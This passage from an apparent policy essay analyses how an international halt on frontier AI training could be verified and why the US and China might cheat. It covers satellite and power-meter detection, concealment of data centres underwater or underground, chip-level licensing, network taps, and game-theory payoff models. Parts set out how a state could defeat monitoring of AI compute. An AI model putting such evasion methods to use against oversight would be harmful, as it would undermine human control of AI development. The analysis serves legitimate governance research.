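| 100,000 | 100 to 200 MW | Very large cooling plant | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days | 234 days |

If the cap is 10^24 FLOP, as in the MIRI draft, satellites would probably miss a 1,000-chip site that was breaking it, and the site could finish its run before inspectors had chosen which building to visit. If the cap were 10^27 FLOP, the same site would need 64 years to reach it. Even a site with 10,000 chips, about the smallest that satellites seem to detect reliably, would need more than six years.

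The looser cap is easier to police but allows much larger training runs. People who think today's models are already close to dangerous would want the stricter cap and would have to accept a real chance that some violations go undetected. The detection problem is much less serious for those who think the danger begins well above 10^25 FLOP.

Several small sites could also work together. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect anyone trying to break an agreement to do this, and conclude that monitors may have to cover even fairly small data centres, such as those with 5,000 chips. Twenty hidden sites of that size would match one site of 100,000 chips, before any losses from slow connections.

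But splitting a training run can also expose it. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a run's distinctive traffic normally stays inside the building, so an eavesdropper sees little, and a site that disconnects from the internet reveals nothing. A run spread over several sites has to send some of that traffic between them, and Barnett proposes that internet providers look for it there.

### When someone is trying to hide

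These detection limits do not account for deliberate concealment. If a state does try to hide capacity, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes infrared imaging as particularly promising for finding concealed sites because their heat is difficult to mask. It also lists ways to evade it, such as building underground or pumping the heat into a large body of water.

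Water turns out to hide heat very well. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examine an extreme case, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents in sealed pods on the seabed. The warming of the water is roughly

temperature rise = heat output / (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of the cluster × depth of mixing).

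The calculation assumes a heat output of 200 MW, a cluster 100 metres wide, mixing through 10 metres of water, and a heat capacity of 4 million joules per cubic metre per degree. A current of 0.17 metres a second would then limit the warming to 0.3°C, which is within the natural variation of sea surface temperature. Coastal currents are usually much faster. In a calm lake the water would warm by about 0.7 to 2.4°C, so a cheat would have to avoid sheltered places.

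The pods' transformers would also hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and a floating microphone could probably pick this up from 5 to 20 kilometres away. A microphone that close would usually be inside the country's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometres from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so an inspector who heard the sound would still need an underwater vehicle to see what was making it.

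The weak points of the scheme are construction and repairs. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables that a seabed site needs. Commercial ships carry transponders, and radar satellites can spot ships that switch them off. As for repairs, Meta's training run for Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Technicians fix many such faults by hand, for example by unplugging and cleaning an optical connector, which is very hard to do on the seabed.

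Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would do better to put its chips underground or in an ordinary industrial building than on the seabed. This is not very reassuring, because they examine those options only briefly. Chips could reach a factory in normal deliveries, and nobody would notice staff coming and going. Koopmanschap and Barten say their own study under-investigates active concealment, and finding disguised factories probably deserves more research than searching the seabed.

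### People, purchases and visits

The figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents is based on a single study of open sources by Clymer. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, and that intelligence agencies may have undisclosed abilities. A state that hides a site from satellites still has to hire people and buy equipment.

Wasil and colleagues propose offering money and protection to employees, contractors and local residents who report hidden sites. They cite a case in which three people received $83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch, which paid $415 million to settle. A government hiding a project can stop its staff from contacting inspectors, so Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular in-person interviews. Small sites are again harder to find, because fewer people know about them.

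Purchases leave records that the cheating state may not control. As *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out, a data centre needs many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' documents could reveal an undeclared one. A company that buys cooling equipment for 10 MW but has no known site for it would be worth investigating. Customs data could show a surge of chips into a region with few declared data centres, and banks could flag large payments to chip makers. A cheating state could try to avoid detection by using shell companies, older chips or chips made at home.

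Scher and Thiergart would put most of the effort into tracking chips rather than looking for buildings. Inspectors would start with owners' reports and factories' shipping records, then visit the sites, count the chips, and make sure they stay there. This seems right, because the records can show that a chip is missing even if inspectors can't find it. The approach works much better for Nvidia's chips than for Huawei's, unless China opens its factory records. It also depends on starting early, because a state that expects an agreement has a strong reason to move chips before the counting begins. The two governments would therefore gain by collecting sales records now, even if they never agree on a halt.

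These clues raise suspicions that inspectors then have to check in person. In a challenge inspection, one party names a site and inspectors arrive at short notice. Koopmanschap and Barten find this measure in six of the eight proposals. A thousand H100s fill 125 servers, few enough to load onto trucks, so a delay of several days could give the operator time to remove them. The power supply and cooling would be harder to remove, and their presence in a supposed warehouse would be suspicious. Inspectors could also adopt a practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency and compare declared data centres with their building plans to check for hidden rooms.

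Visits would help only if inspectors had good leads. With 1,000 suspicious buildings and 20 visits a year, inspectors choosing at random would have a 2% chance each year of picking the right one. The host might also refuse a visit. Teague and colleagues say it is suspicious for a state to reject sensors off its coast. Refusing a visit is suspicious too, but governments have honest reasons to keep foreigners out of military bases. Iraq accepted nuclear inspections but still hid much of its weapons programme from inspectors before 1991.

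### What a hostile state can refuse

| Method | Access it needs | How a state could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | None | Build underground, disguise the building, hide the heat in water |
| Aircraft and drones | Permission to fly over | Close the airspace |
| Electricity records | Help from the power company, or spying | Withhold the records, generate power on site |
| Interception of network traffic | None, though sensors may need to be close | Disconnect the site |
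| Ground and sea sensors | A place near the site | Keep sensors away, dampen vibration and noise |
| Customs, bank and supplier records | Help from the countries and firms that hold them | Use shell companies and domestic suppliers |
| Informants and spies | A safe way to reach insiders | Use few staff and isolate them |
| Challenge inspections | The host's consent | Refuse, delay, empty the building |

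The published studies disagree about whether using electricity data to find undeclared computing capacity requires cooperation. Wasil and colleagues count this method among those that need no approval from the suspected state, because a rival could steal the grid data. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that the power company has to cooperate, and they note that a site with its own generators would not appear in the company's records.

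A state that refused all cooperation could keep out aircraft, ground sensors and inspectors, but it could not stop satellites from passing overhead, foreign suppliers from sharing their sales records or its own engineers from defecting. Satellites and supplier records work best on large sites, so a cap of 10^27 FLOP might still be enforceable against such a state, while enforcing a cap of 10^24 FLOP would depend mostly on spies and informants.

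## Checking what declared chips are used for

Inspectors who have found a data centre and counted its chips still don't know what the chips are being used for. The same chips can be used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. To enforce a halt, inspectors would have to establish that no forbidden training took place, which is harder than confirming that some permitted work did.

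Inspectors would also have to check how the chips are used without learning too much about the work itself. Model weights, training data and code are a laboratory's most valuable secrets, and a rival that obtained them could use them at once. Some data centres also run military or intelligence work. Neither side can rely on the other's equipment. American inspectors would have little reason to believe a report from a Huawei chip in a Chinese data centre, and Chinese officials reportedly distrust Nvidia's chips.

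*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, mostly at the research organisation RAND, breaks the task at a declared site into three checks: that the declared work happened as described, that it follows the rules, and that the chips did nothing else. The last check involves accounting for the chips' time. A site with 100,000 H100s, for example, has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The operator lists the jobs that used those hours, inspectors check the list, and any hours left over must be too few for a violation.

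How much error inspectors can accept depends on the cap. One percent of a 100,000-chip site is a thousand chips, which could exceed the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP within a month but would need a thousand times as long to exceed a cap of 10^27. Under the lower cap, inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of a large site's computation.

### Rerunning a sample of the work

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early and influential scheme for checking what chips are used for. First, a chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, copies the part of the model in the chip's memory at random moments and computes a hash of it. A hash is a short string that works like a fingerprint. The same data always gives the same hash, but nobody can reconstruct the data from it. Inspectors can therefore be given the hash without seeing the data, which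 stays with the operator.

The operator also keeps a transcript of every training run, including the training data, the settings and copies of the weights saved during the run. Inspectors pick chips at random and either visit them or have them sent to a neutral site. They check the serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. The operator then has to produce a transcript that accounts for each hash. Repeating a whole run would take as much computing as the original, so inspectors rerun only parts of it and check whether the results match.

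If a forbidden run uses n of an operator's C chips, inspectors need to check about

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (n / C)(1 − e^(−fT)))

chips every T days to catch it with probability p, where f is the number of snapshots each chip saves per day. Shavit uses a 30-day period, one snapshot every ten days and a 90% chance of detection. For a site with 100,000 H100s and a cap of 10^24 FLOP, n is about 390 at full speed, so inspectors would check around 630 chips a month. Strictly, this catches runs that reach twice the cap, because a snapshot from before the cap shows nothing illegal.

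Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could police training runs of 10^25 FLOP worldwide, fewer than the 280 who worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 2021. He assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and 1,000 checks a year per inspector. Governments could also afford the roughly 1,500 inspectors that the same formula gives for a cap of 10^24 FLOP and today's 20.2 million frontier chips, if each chip is as fast as an H100.

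Timing is a bigger problem than staffing. A monthly check would find a violation only after it had happened, because a large site could break a cap of 10^24 FLOP within hours. The scheme is therefore better at deterring breaches than at interrupting them. Many chips already in use also lack the security features the scheme needs. Because the firmware can't reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, Shavit's scheme would have to exempt some chips.

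Inspectors can also rerun a random sample of the work a data centre has logged. Suppose the log divides a month's work into segments, and 500 of the entries are false because the chips were really training a forbidden model. If inspectors rerun each segment with a probability of 1%, their chance of picking at least one false segment is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%. With 100 false segments, it would be 63%. For scale, a thousand H100s training for 23 days to reach 10^24 FLOP would fill 500 segments of a little over an hour each.

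That 99.3% depends on several assumptions. The operator must commit to the log, for example by handing over hashes, before inspectors choose which segments to rerun. The choice must be random, and a rerun must expose any false segment it covers. If reruns exposed only half of the false segments they covered, the chance of detection would fall to about 92%. Above all, the log must include all the computing. If the operator left out the forbidden run, inspectors could rerun the entire log and find nothing wrong.

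Reruns are also less exact than the calculation implies, because the same training job can give slightly different numbers each time. Inspectors therefore have to accept approximate matches. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might pass off results it never computed, and they list better tests for this among the field's open problems. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes smaller checks. The operator records hashes at the boundaries between blocks of a model's layers, so a checker can recompute a single block inside a protected part of a processor. But the method is meant for customers who pay a company to adapt a model, and a hostile state would be a much tougher adversary than such a company.

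### Machines that both sides can trust

The machines used for rerunning would handle the operator's secrets, so both sides need to trust them. Baker and colleagues suggest a small "trusted cluster" for which the inspecting side would supply and guard the chips, so that it can believe the results. The inspected side would control the room around them, blocking wired connections and radio signals, searching people as they leave and limiting the output, perhaps to a single "pass" or "fail".

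Harack, Trager and colleagues base their design in *Verification for International AI Governance* on the same idea. They would install simple, single-purpose verification hardware in ordinary data centres and send its records to a data centre that both countries have verified. That data centre would run the checks without revealing the underlying data. They deliberately assume difficult conditions, in which training works well across many small sites, algorithms improve fast, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and a treaty may have to cover that secret work too.

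The last assumption matters a lot for a halt, because a single military data centre exempted from the treaty could be big enough to break a strict cap within days. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspectors have less reason to enter those sites.

They judge that rules on data-centre computing are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. In their abstract, they write "within a few years" and expect some agreements to need major investment. The five-year estimate is an informed guess about hardware that engineers have not yet built or tested against attacks. It also has less independent support than it seems to, because Aaron Scher co-wrote both this report and the one by Scher and Thiergart, and Miles Brundage co-wrote both this report and the RAND paper.

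IFP describes another option, in which a trusted AI system would read the sensitive material, report only whether the operator had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. Such a system could handle questions too complicated for a fixed test. But both governments would have to trust the same system, and IFP expects a constant contest with operators who try to manipulate it.

### Watching the cables

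Reruns check the work an operator has declared, so inspectors need another way to notice work missing from the log. One is a network tap, a device that records the data on a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a gateway for every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. The gateway computes hashes of all the traffic and sends them to the inspectors, who can later demand the original data behind any hash for checking in a secure facility.

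The gateway protects secrets because inspectors receive only hashes, and optical splitters let the operator see exactly what the inspectors receive. The two sides don't have to trust the same processor. If 0.1% of all records were misreported, checking 3,200 at random would have a 96% chance of catching at least one, however much traffic had passed through. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus comparatively cheap parts.

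Someone would have to guard the building to make sure it had no other connection. Although the gateway doesn't directly stop hidden training, it is meant to stop the operator from getting the results out. This is still useful because a model that can never leave the building is worth less, but an operator could keep improving it there until the agreement collapsed.

Taps between the chips would show more, since chips that train a model together exchange data constantly. Baker and colleagues point out that recording all of this traffic would mean redesigning proprietary equipment, some of which sits in the same package as the chip. The inspectors' equipment would also need the keys to any encrypted traffic.

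### Measuring power

During training, chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the power they draw rises and falls in a regular cycle. Running a model for many customers produces a much less regular pattern. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a whole facility could detect the cycle. In simulated data, their method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needs only two meter readings a second.

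Each test covers five minutes, so at that rate a permanently monitored site would raise about three false alarms a day. Pooling a day's readings makes false alarms much rarer. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run, the method still caught at least 87% of runs over a day against the most effective disguise in the study. In small experiments, that disguise raised the computation needed for training by 93% to 267%. These figures are encouraging, but all the power readings came from a model of a data centre. The method also detects non-training loads that have a similar cycle.

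Tests on real chips are more advanced but much smaller. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power draw of one H200 and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models the classifier had not seen. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) reached about 98% across nine types of chip using readings from the chips' own software, but an inspector who doesn't trust the operator can't rely on software the operator runs.

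Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried a stricter test by training a detector only on recordings of permitted work and having it flag anything else. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained training. When training ran in bursts during declared inference, it caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

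The experiment used one H200 chip and a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The detector also needs an accurate recording of permitted work. If the recording leaves out a normal activity, the detector usually raises constant alarms, so inspectors can at least see that something is wrong. But a corrupted recording can make the detector miss training with no sign of a problem, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely.

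False alarms could become a serious problem at full scale. A site with 100,000 chips would have about 11,000 an hour if each chip produced them at the rate in Kimpson's test. Inspectors could probably ignore most isolated alarms, since a large training run should set off thousands at once.

Power readings are most useful for a simple rule, such as "no training at this site". They don't show what a model is learning, so they can't distinguish a permitted medical model from a forbidden general one. They would help even less with IFP's proposed limits on automated AI research, because a model that answers customers' questions and a model that designs better algorithms are both doing inference.

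### Limiting the links between chips

Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical by restricting how fast groups of chips can communicate. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to everything else. The slow link can carry text but not the updates that chips exchange when they train a model together.

If the link carries one megabyte a second, it can send roughly 250,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second. Training a model with 100 billion parameters produces about 200 gigabytes of updates at each step, assuming two bytes per parameter, and sending them once over the link would take more than two days.

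Limiting communication between chips needs only minor changes to existing equipment, according to Scher and Thiergart, and inspectors would not have to see any code. They would need physical access to check the cables and make sure nobody had added more. The main weakness is that researchers keep finding ways to train models with less communication, so the limit would have to tighten over time.

The group of chips can also be big enough to exceed the cap on its own. At half of peak speed, 128 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in less than two days, 10^23 in 18 days and 10^24 in about six months. Slow links would therefore work well with a cap of 10^27, but under the MIRI draft each group would have to be much smaller or also be monitored in other ways.

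### Controls built into the chip

Chips could also provide evidence of how they are used. Many already support secure boot, which is meant to ensure that they run only approved system software, and confidential computing, which lets an agreed program use data without exposing it. Baker and colleagues explain how a chip with these features could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. Inspectors would learn more from the certificate than from any outside sensor, without seeing the data. The UK's AI Security Institute has used some of the same features in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined.

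Licensing would turn this reporting into a means of enforcement. A chip would slow down or stop unless it regularly received a signed permit, which inspectors could withhold from an operator who broke the rules. Undeclared chips with this feature would stop working too. But each government would fear that the other could switch off its data centres in a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve a shutdown, or letting inspectors see every permit but not refuse any.

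The main weakness is security, since the operator has the chip and can study it indefinitely. Baker and colleagues report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in such features from Intel and AMD in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and replacing today's 20.2 million frontier chips at the same price would cost about $600 billion.

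A cheaper option is to put a separate secure processor beside each existing chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. Researchers call this a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared work or control which other chips it communicates with. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. That now looks optimistic, because *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists on-chip metering and hardware-enabled enforcement among mechanisms that "do not yet exist at governance grade".

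### Inspectors, cameras and the power switch

Resident inspectors need no new technology. They could count the chips, seal the racks and install cameras to show whether anyone moved a chip or touched a meter. Data centres already use security cameras, and the IAEA has versions that reveal tampering. But cameras can't show what a chip is computing, so inspectors would also need to read the code and the records of which jobs ran where.

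This access would expose trade secrets to inspectors, who would remember them after leaving. The operator's staff could accompany inspectors everywhere, as hosts do in nuclear arms control, and an agreement could limit what inspectors copy or ask. Scher and Thiergart argue that more access can often make up for missing technology. They seem right, but an agreement reached soon, while the technology is still missing, would then be the most intrusive kind.

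Switching machines off gives the clearest evidence. A chip without power can't train anything, and an ordinary meter, a seal and a camera are enough to show that it stays off. Inspectors learn nothing about the operator's work. The drawback is that the owner also loses the permitted uses. Switching off seems best suited to surplus chips and to short pauses while inspectors investigate. Baker and colleagues suggest such pauses as one response to ambiguous evidence.

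### Six layers of checks

All of these methods have serious weaknesses, so Baker and colleagues would combine them. They propose six layers: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer, if fully built, is meant to be able to verify an agreement by itself. For example, the sensor layer would include trusted clusters for rerunning jobs, because a power meter can't confirm what a job computed.

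If three layers each had a 30% chance of missing a violation and failed independently, all three would miss it less than 3% of the time. The failures would not be fully independent, since a skilled state could prepare for all three layers. But fooling the technical layers takes engineers, and each of them might talk to an inspector or an intelligence agency. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254, though automation may reduce the number of people such projects need.

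Some layers are much closer to ready than others. Baker and colleagues think governments could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews with little preparation, but they expect that determined operators could get around the technical layers until research advances substantially. Their paper is a 2025 working draft that has not been formally peer reviewed. Precise monitoring might require a sensor or tap for every chip, which means millions of devices. Using one for each rack would be cheaper but less accurate, and the lost accuracy would matter most under a strict cap.

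### The pilots of 2026

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, has begun to build some of this. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot system for reruns on a rack of H200s, as well as work on power analysis and ways to wipe a chip's memory. The pilot combines network taps with DiFR, a technique for comparing a model's outputs with those of a rerun. Kimpson's measurements come from an H200 that Amodo hosts, so they are an early published result from this work.

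Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site with racks of H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods. That team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This is a good arrangement because a company that sells verification has a reason to report only its successes. Both projects are still far smaller than a frontier data centre, and neither can fully reproduce the resources of a hostile state.

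IFP thinks technical AI verification needs much more money and coordination. It says that, by optimistic measures, "barely 50 people" work on it worldwide. It proposes an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by CAISI and industry, to set goals, fund research and provide hardware. A single advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack system can cost more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions. The companies involved can afford this much more easily than a university laboratory can.

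The consortium would also run prize competitions. In the most ambitious one, each team would get a small cluster and enter mock agreements with the others. Prizes would go to teams that cheated without getting caught and to teams that proved another had cheated. Simpler prizes could reward progress on zero-knowledge proofs, a form of cryptography that can prove which model produced an answer without revealing anything else. These proofs currently take far too much computing power for frontier models. An earlier competition, ZPrize, paid out more than $4 million and typically made such cryptography 2 to 11 times faster.

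Finally, IFP wants the consortium to build a fully verifiable data centre, to show that the parts work together at an acceptable cost. It expects this to take a series of pilots, with intelligence agencies trying to break each one. However, China may not trust equipment developed under American leadership. IFP acknowledges this but considers speed more important than foreign support, which may be a mistake because the two rivals have to share the tool.

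### What governments could use now

| Method | Readiness at the end of 2026 | What inspectors would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts, seals and cameras | Usable now | Layout of the site |
| Reading code and job records | Usable now | Trade secrets, possibly military ones |
| Staff interviews | Usable now | Whatever staff reveal |
| Switching chips off | Usable now | Nothing about the work |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Minor changes to existing equipment | How the machines connect |
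| Power meters | Tests on single chips and in simulation | The type of work, at most |
| Network taps | Designs and an early pilot | Hashes, if the design works |
| Reruns on trusted machines | Early pilot, probably years from full use | A pass or a fail |
| Secure reporting and licensing by chips | Years away, and may need new chips | Signed summaries |

Methods that work today either reveal a lot of secret information or stop a lot of legitimate work. IFP says that governments wanting a reliable agreement now would probably have to carry out large-scale inspections or shut down data centres. Most methods that protect secrets better need years of development, and some need equipment in every data centre.

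Governments could start with a simple rule and add finer ones later. They could switch off surplus chips, allow only inference on the rest, put meters on every site, and give inspectors the right to see job records when a meter gave an unusual reading. The meters could raise an alarm within minutes, much sooner than monthly sampling of chips would. Inspectors would not have to judge which training was harmless, because none would be allowed. But this would stop useful training, including work on medical models, and would require each government to let a rival's inspectors into its most valuable data centres.

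## Why rivals hesitate to stop first

A halt would require both the United States and China to stop their most advanced AI work, and even if inspections worked, each would fear being the only one that stopped. Whether this fear rules out a halt depends on what each government would do if it were sure the other would stop. Two simple models from game theory lead to opposite answers, and people often confuse them.

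### Two kinds of race

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both prefer a joint halt to a joint race. The table ranks each state's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the American ranking listed first.

| | China halts | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States halts | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

With these payoffs, Washington would race even if it were certain that Beijing would halt, because it would get 4 by racing and 3 by halting. Trust therefore doesn't help, and a halt lasts only if something changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for cheating.

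In an assurance game, also called a trust dilemma, each state likes a joint halt best but would rather race than halt alone.

| | China halts | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States halts | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here a state wants to halt if it expects the other to halt. If the rankings were also the outcomes' values, a state should halt once it thought the other was more than 50% likely to do so. If halting alone were a disaster, worth −5 instead of 1, the state would have to be more than 87.5% sure that the other would halt.

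The game rivals are playing depends on what their leaders believe about winning. If they think the winner would survive and gain a decisive advantage (enough power to dominate everyone else), then racing while the rival stops looks like the best outcome, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If they think the winner would probably lose control of its AI, they would rather nobody won, but they may still race if they fear a rival who thinks otherwise. If they think the winner would survive but not gain a decisive advantage, falling behind is less dangerous and the pressure to race is weaker.

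*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) puts numbers on these beliefs. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none, and it compares how bad catastrophe would be with how good winning safely would be. If two equally capable states are in a winner-take-all contest and uncertainty about the technology is fairly low, they face a prisoner's dilemma when leaders think catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they face an assurance game. Above 8.9 times, a state should pause even if its rival races. If the loser would still get 30% of the winner's benefit, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

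The exact boundaries depend on the assumed 15%, which is loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper also argues that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, but its evidence is mostly open letters, opinion polls and the 2023 and 2024 safety summits, none of which shows that either government would give up a lead.

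Other models give different answers mainly because they start from different assumptions. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gets a prisoner's dilemma by assuming that a state's security equals its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. The formula leaves out catastrophe, so pausing alone can only make a state less secure. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also assume that superintelligence would be militarily decisive, but add that states care most about survival. They conclude that a race is a trust dilemma because it raises the risks of war between great powers, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy.

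*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) examines a race to AGI, meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. It finds that countries are more likely to speed up when the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risks. When the risks are greater, countries may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. The basic model assumes that one country will certainly build AGI and lets each choose only between normal and accelerated development, so it has limited bearing on a complete stop. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding shared risks to the game could create conditions for cooperation.

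A race could also continue even after both sides had concluded that it was a mistake. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which each state expects to lose from racing but to lose more by coming second. It concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. Inspections and penalties could change those payoffs.

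### When cheating pays

Suppose both states have agreed to halt. Let d be the chance that others catch a cheat in time to stop it, G the gain from cheating successfully, and P the penalty for being caught. Cheating pays if

(1 − d)G > dP.

Compliance therefore requires d to exceed G / (G + P). If the gain G is 10 and the penalty P is 5, the chance of catching a violation in time must be above two thirds. Raising the penalty to 20 would lower that threshold to one third. If the gain were 100 and the penalty still 5, inspectors would need to catch more than 95% of violations in time. Three layers of inspection that each missed 30% of violations would meet that standard only if their failures were close to independent.

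Inspectors need to discover a forbidden training run before it produces a decisive advantage, because afterward they may be unable to punish anyone.

The penalty for breaking a halt also has to be believable. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that Washington usually avoids confronting violators and keeps honouring agreements long after its opponents have stopped, because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If Beijing expects this, better inspections alone won't deter it from cheating.

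The penalty for cheating can be a lost benefit rather than a threat. In the model in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), a state caught cheating also loses whatever the agreement gave it. Scher and colleagues suggest offering members security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Both would raise the penalty, P, because a state caught cheating could lose them.

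The expected gain from cheating depends on how safe the cheating country thinks its own project is. Suppose a secret project would certainly produce superintelligence but had a 15% chance of ending in catastrophe. If V is the value of success and L the loss from catastrophe, the expected gain is 0.85V − 0.15L. That is positive unless the catastrophe is more than about 5.7 times as bad as success is good, so a leader who accepted that the danger was real could still be tempted to cheat.

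### "They would cheat"

The most common American objection to a halt is that the United States cannot stop because China would cheat. Someone in Beijing could make the same argument about the United States.

| Premise | In Washington | In Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating would go unseen | China can hide chips and silence witnesses | The United States has more chips to hide and better spies |
| The cheat would gain | A secret project could give China a superintelligence it controlled | A secret American project would start from better models |
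| The lead would last | The United States could never catch up | China could never catch up, especially without foreign chips |
| Racing is safer | At least the United States might win | At least China would not depend on American promises |

The Beijing column is partly inferred, but there are signs that people in China worry about an American lead. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who reacted to its Mythos Preview model by writing that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a machine gun. The Cairo Review suggests that officials in Beijing know many Americans expect AGI to bring a decisive advantage, but have probably not thought through what follows.

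Whether cheating would be detected depends heavily on how strict the cap is. Satellites would probably miss a hidden site with 1,000 H100s, which could break a cap of 10^24 FLOP within a month but would need decades to break one of 10^27. Sceptics are therefore largely right to doubt that today's tools could enforce a strict cap, but much less so for a loose one. They also tend to consider only cheating by the other side. A closed state can isolate witnesses more easily, but the United States has more chips, so a small error in its chip records could hide a larger project.

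A country that cheated on a halt would gain only if it could control the AI it built. A secret project would probably have fewer experts and less outside scrutiny than an open one, which makes an accident more likely. The best argument against relying on this risk to deter cheating is that the leaders most willing to cheat would be those most confident of staying in control, so general warnings would deter them least.

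The belief that a lead would last has prominent supporters. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post that disputes the argument, quotes one of them, Hunter Ash: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." In early 2025, Dario Amodei said that whoever dominated AI would have "military and economic dominance everywhere", according to CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Anthropic was more cautious in a 2026 paper, which says the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. But the paper also argues that a lead in chips compounds, because more chips allow more experiments, which produce better algorithms and models that help build their successors.

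Under a halt, a country that cheated would need to turn a small secret project into an irreversible advantage before its rival could respond. Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States could have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened export controls. Restarting American data centres would then be a powerful response to Chinese cheating, provided it came early enough. This doesn't reassure Beijing, which would have far less computing power to restart if the United States cheated.

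Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that losing the race is much less frightening if AGI doesn't bring a decisive advantage, and that a country has no urgent need to race if nobody else is racing. Some evidence suggests that Chinese companies are racing. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment, according to Roussel and colleagues. This shows Alibaba's ambition, but it doesn't establish that the Chinese government would refuse a halt.

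Even a halt that China might break could be safer for Americans than a race. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning a race, and whoever wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose also that under a halt, China has a 20% chance of cheating and winning, with the same 15% risk of catastrophe if it does.

| Outcome | Race | Halt that China might break |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 15% | 3% |
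| China wins safely | 17% | 17% |
| United States wins safely | 68% | 0% |
| Halt holds | 0% | 80% |

As long as successful cheating is no more likely than losing the race, the halt carries less risk of catastrophe than racing and no more risk of a Chinese victory. But it gives up a 68% chance of a safe American victory and whatever medical and economic benefits that would bring. People who think catastrophe is very unlikely should still prefer to race. AI researchers disagree about how likely catastrophe is. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, from AI that outperforms people at every task.

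### The case for a democratic lead

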